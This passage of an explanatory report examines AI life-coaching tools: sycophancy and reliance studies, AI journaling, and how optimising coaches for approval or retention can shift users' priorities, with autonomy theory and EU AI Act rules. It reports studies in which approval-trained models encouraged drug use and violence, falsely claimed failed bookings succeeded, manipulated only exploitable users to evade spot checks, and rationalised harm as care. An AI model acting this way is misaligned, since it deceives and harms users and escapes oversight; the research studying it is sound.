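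The comparison was also extreme. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the AI was instructed to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the 13 per cent may therefore reflect a dislike of being condemned. The researchers say they had no neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement.

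The results on judgement should carry over to coaching fairly well, especially to the review of a bad week. A user who blames their boss for every missed workout is giving a one-sided account, much like someone describing a quarrel, and a sycophantic coach would accept it. But a coach with activity records has something to check the account against. Human coaches can flatter too. In another of the experiments, people who believed a person had written the AI's reply trusted it more than those who knew it came from an AI, and flattery distorted their judgement about as much.

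### Severe reliance in real conversations

Experiments of this kind exclude people in crisis and last minutes or weeks, so they could miss rare but serious cases. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts seldom show what someone truly values, so the researchers had Claude rate each conversation's potential to disempower the user.

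Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might badly distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5 per cent about health, and less than 1 per cent about software development. People who use Claude to manage their lives spend more of their time on relationships, lifestyle and health, so the overall rate understates their exposure.

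Sharma and colleagues rated reliance separately as mild (habitual checking or some discomfort without AI), moderate (difficulty functioning without it) or severe (being unable to function without it). They analysed 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance. If those were all the cases in the sample, the rate was about 0.26 per cent, or one in 390. In some of the most severe cases, people asked whether to shower or eat first and worried about running out of messages. About a quarter of the 3,850 conversations came from people with no working support from anyone else.

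These cases resemble dependence on a coach more closely than anything in the experiments, but a transcript can't show whether AI caused the difficulty. Some users said their brains could not hold structure alone. They may have lost a skill, or AI may finally have given them some help with a lifelong problem. The rating scheme can also misclassify coaching as disempowerment. One sign of moderate risk was a pattern of asking "what should I do", an ordinary question for a coach.

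Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a rater who always chose "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation in isolation. If someone asked for a plan every morning, each conversation might look unremarkable, and this method would not detect that they had stopped planning for themselves.

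In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower them got more approval than average. Approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, which is to be expected because those signs often included expressions of regret. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings. A coaching company therefore can't use satisfaction scores to rule out harm. The high ratings also don't prove that users were misled, because someone who asks for a ready-made message and gets one has reason to be pleased.

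The share of risky conversations in this rated sample rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the AI had changed, people had become more willing to confide in it, or different people had begun leaving ratings.

### Diaries, calendars and human coaches

Many people would struggle without their diary, and few see that as a problem. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about satellite navigation. Most people can no longer find their way by the stars, but they can still get where they want to go. On this view, losing a skill matters when a person needs it to understand their situation, work out what they value or act on it. The ability to decide which appointments to make often meets that standard, while the ability to remember them rarely does.

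Comparing an AI coach to a diary works well for reminders and records. It works less well for advice on priorities, because a diary stores decisions that someone has already made, while a coach can propose the decision, give reasons for it and praise the user for agreeing.

Human coaches also give advice and help people think, and the trial of human coaching for business students roughly tests what happens when that help stops. Three months after the sessions ended, the coached students' advantage had shrunk, but they had not fallen behind uncoached students. Six one-hour sessions with an end date leave much more time to practice without the coach than a chatbot that is always available, so people who stop using an AI coach may not do as well.

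Offloading can also free time and attention for better things. A parent who no longer has to plan the week's meals may have more patience for the children. But people may not use the freed time that way. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people socialised more when they lost access to AI, and their working hours did not change reliably. This gives little support to the idea that AI had been freeing time to spend with other people, although it might have been saving effort that doesn't show up in hours worked.

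A fair withdrawal trial should therefore compare people who lose an AI coach with people who lose a paper planner they have been using. If both groups struggle equally, the problem is the loss of a familiar aid. The trial would show that AI coaches carry a special risk only if the AI group struggled more.

### AI-guided journaling

Guided questions may prompt reflection that would not otherwise happen. *Actor's Note* (2026), which describes a journaling tool for actors, cites earlier research finding that light guidance deepens reflection and helps people keep it up. Studies of AI journaling generally report more self-awareness and better adherence than with unguided journaling. However, unguided journaling is easy to improve on, and a printed list of questions also provides guidance.

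The career trial that Nepal and colleagues analysed compared a chatbot with just such a list. People wrote about as much with the chatbot (1,430 words each) as with the list (1,440). Of the 6,491 messages that users sent in the larger study, only two shared more than a fifth of their wording with the chatbot's previous message. The chatbot almost never answered its own questions for the user. The transcripts therefore show that users handed over very little of their reflection, although those who used the chatbot ended up slightly less committed to their plans.

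The chatbot rarely tested people's thinking. In the larger study, it was instructed to ask gently challenging questions, but it raised a doubt or counterargument in only 1.2 per cent of its messages, and 55 per cent of users never received one. It praised people about equally often whether they were exploring options, describing a problem or typing a few words. Users' own insights appeared in 14.6 per cent of messages in the first session, which covered their past and interests, but in only 2.8 per cent during planning. About two-thirds of users said afterwards that the programme had not changed how they thought about themselves.

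Pressing people for an answer also did not help much. When someone sidestepped a request and the chatbot repeated it, just over half of the exchanges led to a decision, but the wording was more hesitant than in other decisions. A person who still says "both" after a second request may need more time, and a form would have let them move on.

Other experiments suggest that AI changes the experience of reflection more reliably than its results. In *Letters from Future Self* (2025), young adults exchanged letters with their future selves as a career exercise. Adding AI made the exercise more engaging, but the benefits were similar without it. In a study of 111 Chinese university students, *AI-Guided Value Clarification and Wise Reasoning* (Wen and Ma, 2026) found a clearer advantage for AI guidance, which improved students' sense of what they valued, of being authentic and of being in control.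 Wise reasoning, however, improved with a questionnaire that used similar prompts, so the AI may have made students feel surer of their values without improving how they reasoned about them.

Reflection also has to change behaviour to help people reach their goals. *Not All Nudges Land* (2026) found that suggestions from an AI journal changed some behaviours more than others, and that people did not always act on the intentions they formed. The same gap between intention and action limits other kinds of coaching.

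The risk of handing over reflection is greater with apps that do more of the writing. *Reflective Agency* examines six AI journaling apps and concludes that too much automation can erode users' sense of agency. It relies on an analysis of the apps' features and on users' reactions, so it identifies a plausible harm but doesn't measure how often it occurs. An app that asks "what made this week hard?" leaves the user to reflect, while one that reads a week of entries and tells the user they are burnt out supplies a conclusion they may accept because it sounds right.

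Researchers could test the difference by randomly assigning people to either kind of app for a few months. They would then give everyone a blank page and ask what had gone badly lately, why, and what they wanted to do about it.

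## How an optimising system can shape a person's priorities

An AI coach can change what people plan for without weakening their ability to plan, so tests for dependence would not detect the change. The risk is greatest when developers have optimised the coach to raise a particular measure, because the priorities that raise it may not be the user's own.

### What developers optimise

Developers can train an AI coach's language model with reinforcement learning, using some measure of success as the reward. They can also keep the model unchanged and test different prompts, reminders and suggested goals on users, keeping whichever score best. Either way, the product moves towards whatever scores well, whether or not anyone at the company intended the result.

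User approval, such as a thumbs up, is the easiest measure to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that it attracts companies because the data are free, satisfied users come back, and ratings help personalise replies. But people usually rate advice before they know how it turned out. For example, someone who wants to skip a run may approve of a coach that agrees. In the study of disempowerment in Claude conversations, the riskier conversations got above-average ratings.

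Retention is how long people keep using the app or paying for it. A coach that works can lose customers, because someone who now runs without needing reminders may cancel the subscription. Optimising for retention therefore favours goals that need constant logging and messages that make a missed day feel serious. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) classifies manipulative chatbot designs, including patterns that prolong or repeat use and language that subtly steers people's choices. A coach could do both by steering users towards goals that keep them in the app.

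Developers can also train a model to predict engagement. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes one built from the records of 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform. It uses a person's history to predict how they will respond to a new item. Developers can then train another system on the predicted responses without waiting for real ones. The method could in principle be used to choose coaching messages, though the paper does not concern coaching.

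Completed goals seem closer to what users want, but a coach can raise the count by steering people towards easy goals, because a trivial goal counts as much as one that would change someone's life. Google's walking system had a similar flaw, since its reward counted only steps and not anything else the user might have done with the time.

### A toy case

Suppose a user has time for one project this season. Goal A is to run ten kilometres, and goal B is to finish a draft of a novel. With the coach's help, A succeeds with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.5. The user gives A a weight of 0.3 and B a weight of 0.7, according to how much finishing each would matter. Multiplying probability by weight gives the expected value of each goal:

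A: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

B: 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35

A coach that maximises completed goals recommends running, although the novel is worth nearly half as much again to this user.

The coach can then change the user's priorities without telling a single lie. It might ask about running more often, praise every run and display a rising graph of distances, while the novel has no graph. Suppose that after some months the user's weights have become 0.6 for running and 0.4 for the novel:

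A: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

B: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20

Running looks like the right recommendation by the user's new weights, and the user may later thank the coach for it, but by the original weights it was a mistake. Better data on success rates can't settle whether the recommendation was right, because the probabilities never changed and the answer depends on which preferences count.

A much smaller shift would have been enough. Running overtakes the novel when its weight, w, satisfies:

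0.8 × w = 0.5 × (1 − w), so w ≈ 0.38

A rise from 0.30 to 0.39 would therefore reverse the recommendation, and few people would notice such a change in themselves.

Nobody's priorities are this exact, and running might even help the writing. Real cases are also harder to interpret. Users of the career coach Leon set far more non-career goals than other participants, but they may already have cared about those goals.

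### Which preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a general mathematical form. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed reward function, which scores each action by its results. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises the total score. Carroll and colleagues instead let the reward function depend on the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action, a, can change θ as well as the state of the world, s. The total becomes:

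total reward = Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Before maximising this sum, the designer must decide which θ to use at each step. Sometimes the choice makes no difference, because one policy is best under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Otherwise the case is "normatively ambiguous", as the toy case is.

People also change their minds without any help, so Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a person's preferences with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. If the user would have lost interest in the novel anyway, the coach has not influenced them in this sense.

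Extending the toy case to two seasons shows how much the choice of preferences matters. In this version, choosing running in the first season shifts the weights before the second, but choosing the novel does not.

| Preferences used to score each season | Novel both times | Running both times |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 | 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48 |
| Held at the time | 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 | 0.24 + 0.48 = 0.72 |
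| Final | 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |

The user's initial preferences favour the novel. Using them as the standard seems safe in one respect, because the coach gets no credit for changing the user's mind, but it can also trap people. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that optimised for his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would later have questioned them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that optimised for his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even after he came to hate it.

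Scoring each season by the preferences held at the time favours running, by a narrow margin. The user loses 0.11 in the first season and gains 0.13 in the second, so the shift raises the total only if the coach plans at least two seasons ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally, for a simple class of cases, that a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to change preferences if the change would bring a higher average reward from then on. Shortening the system's planning horizon is only a partial remedy, because some influence raises the reward immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click straight away even though it later loses the reader's trust. Adding up the two seasons also assumes that a point of value means the same before and after the change, which is doubtful.

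Final preferences are appealing as a standard because people often understand a goal better once they have pursued it. However, they also give the system the most to gain from influencing the person (0.96 against 0.70). Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

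Designers could also judge the coach against the preferences the person would have developed without it. This avoids treating their current priorities as fixed, but nobody can observe what a particular user would have come to want. The coach would also get no credit for helping people do better than they would have alone.

Idealised preferences are those the user would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly. If a designer could identify them, a coach could safely ignore passing moods and flattery. But somebody has to decide what the user would want if they were thinking clearly. A developer who believes that any sensible person would put health before art could build that belief into the coach and call it the user's better judgement.

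A more cautious rule allows the coach to act only if the result is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person might come to have. Suppose that, without the coach, the user would work on the novel with a 0.4 chance of finishing it. Raising that chance to 0.5 improves the result under both the old weights (from 0.28 to 0.35) and the new ones (from 0.16 to 0.20). Switching the user to running improves the result under the new weights but worsens it under the old ones (from 0.28 to 0.24). The rule therefore permits help with the novel but forbids the switch. However, it could also forbid a therapist from challenging Charlie, because the Charlie who likes his unhealthy thoughts might object.

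Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each one either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are small, so they show that each standard can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume that the system has exact information about people's preferences. Real AI coaches have to estimate those preferences, which makes the problem harder.

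### Training on approval

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a model on user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Other language models simulated users and rated its replies. The training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and they repeated the process over several rounds.

Some of the simulated users treated the model as a therapist, told it they badly wanted to do something harmful, and rated it well if it supported them. Others asked for advice on trying something risky, help with a booking, or answers to political questions. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. It also told users that their bookings had gone through when the booking tool had failed.

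The advice conversations are the closest to coaching, because the simulated users had not made up their minds. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful actions such as smoking, and many more users took them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up was unrealistic, because users had a good experience after the harmful action, which raised the ratings they gave later.

In a more realistic version of the therapy-like conversations, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and behaved well with almost everyone else. Spot checks could easily miss this. If 2 per cent of a coach's conversations were harmful, someone who read 50 at random would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no harmful ones (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often showed little change.

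Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the model stopped lying and instead began to talk people out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. An AI coach under similar pressure might talk users out of a hard goal to avoid having to report failure.

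The experiments show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often commercial coaches behave this way. The researchers chose how the simulated users would respond, and the largest model they tested, Gemma-2 27B, is far weaker than the models available in late 2026. Williams and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from real people. In a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, training on human feedback led models to mislead human judges about factual and coding questions.

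*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found that models optimised to compete for audiences could become misaligned, which suggests that the problem extends beyond one-to-one chats. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the US, the UK and India on public policy, finance and health, some with real stakes. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. Research on coaching needs both measures, because clumsy manipulation may have no effect and a large effect may come from honest advice. Anthropic's attempt to make Claude less sycophantic suggests that training can also work in the user's favour.

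### When is a changed priority still one's own?

Philosophers disagree about what makes a preference autonomous, and their accounts give different verdicts on the would-be novelist who now prefers running.

In a 1971 essay, Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. Someone with an addiction may want a drug and also want not to be moved by that craving. For Frankfurt, people act of their own free will when they are moved by a desire that they want to be moved by. By this test, a user who keeps choosing to run acts freely if they are glad to care about running, but not if they wish they cared less about the app's graph.

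Frankfurt's test is too easy to pass, because a coach can also influence what a person wants to want. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, and she ends up happily eating junk food. She passes the test because she wants the food and is content to want it, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

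In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman also considers how a desire developed. He argues, roughly, that a desire is autonomous if the person would not have resisted its development had they paid attention to it, provided that nothing was impairing their ability to reflect. Suppose the user learns that the app praised 60 runs and mentioned the novel twice, because runners complete more goals. The new priority counts as autonomous if they don't mind and say that running has been good for them, but not if they feel that the app manipulated them.

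Christman's test suits coaching better than Frankfurt's because it gives the user something to investigate. But the company holds most of the records the user would need, and months of coaching may have influenced how the user reacts to them. Some people also resent how they came to value something, such as through a strict parent's piano lessons, and still consider the value their own.

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes how priorities can shift without anyone planning it. A couple named John and Shelley went on a long holiday in Europe with a friend and based their plans on their Fitbit step counts. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's target. Nguyen suspects they never consciously decided that steps mattered more.

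Value capture happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers simplified versions of those values, usually numbers, and the simplified versions take over their reasoning. Nguyen's examples include school grades, citation counts and likes on Twitter. Clear numbers have an advantage because they are easy to reason with and to justify to other people. The harm, Nguyen argues, is that people stop adjusting their values in the light of their own experience and adopt them "off the rack".

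On this account, the running graph alone might change the user's priorities, even if no developer had optimised anything. Adding a word count for the novel would balance the display, but it could lead the user to write long chapters instead of good ones. Coaches that turn every wish into a measurable target therefore carry some risk of value capture. Conversation could reduce the risk because a chatbot, unlike a pedometer, can ask whether the chapter was any good.

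In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen's account of value capture includes values that are still developing. Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who develop new values on purpose. Someone bored by classical music, for example, may take a music class in the hope of coming to love it. They know they can't yet fully appreciate their reason for going. Callard argues that this can be rational, and that the learner is responsible for the change even though teachers help.

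The shift towards running could be a success if the user had said at the start that they wanted to become someone who cares about fitness, though judging the coach by the initial weights alone would count it as a failure. If the shift came from praise that the user never thought about, it wasn't aspiration, even if the final weights were the same. A questionnaire given only at the end could not distinguish the two cases, so a coach or researcher would need to ask at the start how the user hopes to change.

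### Human coaches, consent and better values

Human coaches shape goals too. Clients often pay them to do it, and the coaches may also benefit from repeat business. A good coach might help someone see that the promotion they want would make them miserable. Influencing goals is therefore not wrong in itself, and an AI coach shouldn't have to avoid it altogether.

A popular coaching app can push all its users in the same direction, whereas human coaches have different biases and a limited number of clients. The International Coaching Federation gives software's scale as one reason for having minimum standards. If an app slightly favours goals that are easy to complete, many users who wanted to write a novel could end up taking up running instead. However, a company can log and correct its software's suggestions far more easily than anyone can check what thousands of human coaches say in private.

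Users' consent to coaching, which companies can also cite in their defence, covers only what users understand. Someone who asks for help with their goals has not obviously agreed to a change in which goals matter to them. A person's earlier and later instructions can also conflict. Suppose Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then her views change and she asks it to order some. The assistant can follow only one of these instructions. Consent is more convincing when it is specific and can be withdrawn, as when someone asks a coach to help them care less about work and can call it off. Even then, people can't fully know in advance what having the new values will be like.

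A harder objection to answer is that values can change for the better. A coach that never influenced values would be little use to someone who wanted to become less envious. Carroll and colleagues accept that influence is the main purpose of some systems, including educational assistants and therapy chatbots. Still, the person's later approval is not enough to show that a change is an improvement, since harmful influence can produce approval too. It would be further evidence if the new priority lasted after the coaching ended, or if close friends thought the person was better off. It also matters whether the change benefits the company. If a user stops caring about streaks and cancels the app, the change probably did not result from the app optimising for retention.

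### Comparing the defences

A coach can keep its predictions separate from the user's values by explaining each suggestion. In the toy case, it could report that similar users finish the running goal about 80 per cent of the time and the novel about 50 per cent, then leave the user to decide which matters more.

A model's caring explanation of its advice is weak evidence that the advice is good. Williams and colleagues gave one of their trained models private space to reason before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even when the researchers had made that justification as hard as possible. Users would learn more if the company told them what it optimises for.

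Asking users what matters to them before advising them records their priorities before the coach has had much chance to change them. It may also strengthen commitment, as writing their own goals did for participants in Chi and colleagues' experiment. But the questions can steer people too. GROW's questions cover four areas of life, so someone who cares most about religion or politics has to fit that into one of them. If developers choose the wording that leads to the most completed goals, optimisation again shapes users' priorities.

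Regular reviews let people drop goals that no longer suit them, but they are a poor defence against influence if the coach only asks what the user wants now. Carroll and colleagues point out that people whose preferences have become locked in may repeat them when asked again. In the toy case, the user would report weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the review would confirm the choice of running.

In a better review, the user would see their original answers and how often the coach had raised each goal. They would then say whether they are happy with how the change came about, which is close to Christman's test. They could answer without the coach's comments, or talk it over with a friend. Asking first and reviewing later work best together because the review needs the original answers.

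Developers could also change what the coach optimises by weighting each completed goal by the importance the user gave it at the start. The coach would then recommend the novel. But the weights would need updating as people change, and each update could reflect the coach's own influence on the user's priorities.

A company could test for such influence by giving a random half of new users a version of its coach that never suggests goals, and asking all new users to rate their priorities at the start and six months later. If only the users who received suggestions moved towards easily completed goals, the suggestions would be the likely cause. The experiment would measure the average effect, but each user would still have to judge whether their own change was welcome.

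### Coaching standards and the law

The International Coaching Federation wants AI coaching to help people make choices that "best align with client needs, goals, experiences, and values". By this principle, the coach in the toy case should have recommended the novel at the start, but it could recommend running once the user's weights had shifted. The principle therefore gives little protection against a coach that changes the user's values first. The Federation also wants clients to learn about a system's limitations before coaching begins, which makes their consent better informed, but providers can choose which parts of the standards to meet.

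The EU AI Act has legal force. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if four conditions hold together:

- A company or other organisation puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses one of these techniques.
- The technique is intended to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
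- The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A company can break the rules without meaning to manipulate anyone. The non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain that a system may learn manipulative techniques because they "game" training on human feedback. This happened in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. The guidelines also give the example of a well-being chatbot that exploits people's vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if a heart attack or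 similar harm is reasonably likely and the provider has not taken suitable precautions, even if the provider only wanted to promote a healthy lifestyle.

The coach in the toy case would almost certainly be legal, because taking up running instead of writing a novel is not a significant harm. Its methods might also count as lawful persuasion, which the European Commission distinguishes from manipulation because it is open, gives accurate information and respects people's ability to choose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold for the ban as high and partly subjective. It notes that other EU laws also restrict manipulation. Data protection law requires companies to process personal data fairly, and the Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, though many coaching apps may not count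 as online platforms.

The ban does not cover all hidden influence. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, Arthur Cox's summary of the guidelines, includes a system that uses subliminal techniques to encourage healthy choices, such as giving up smoking, among the examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm. Under Christman's account, the resulting preference might still not be the person's own if they would have resisted the process had they known about it. The Act mainly aims to prevent serious harm, so a company can comply with it and still change people's priorities in ways they would resent.

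Roeingh (2026) reports in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act in September 2026. The act would require providers of AI companions that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and this duty would extend to some general chatbots. Roeingh asks how a provider could test for harm that may emerge only over time. A slow change in priorities would be hard to test for for the same reason, and the duty would cover such a change only if it came with emotional dependence.
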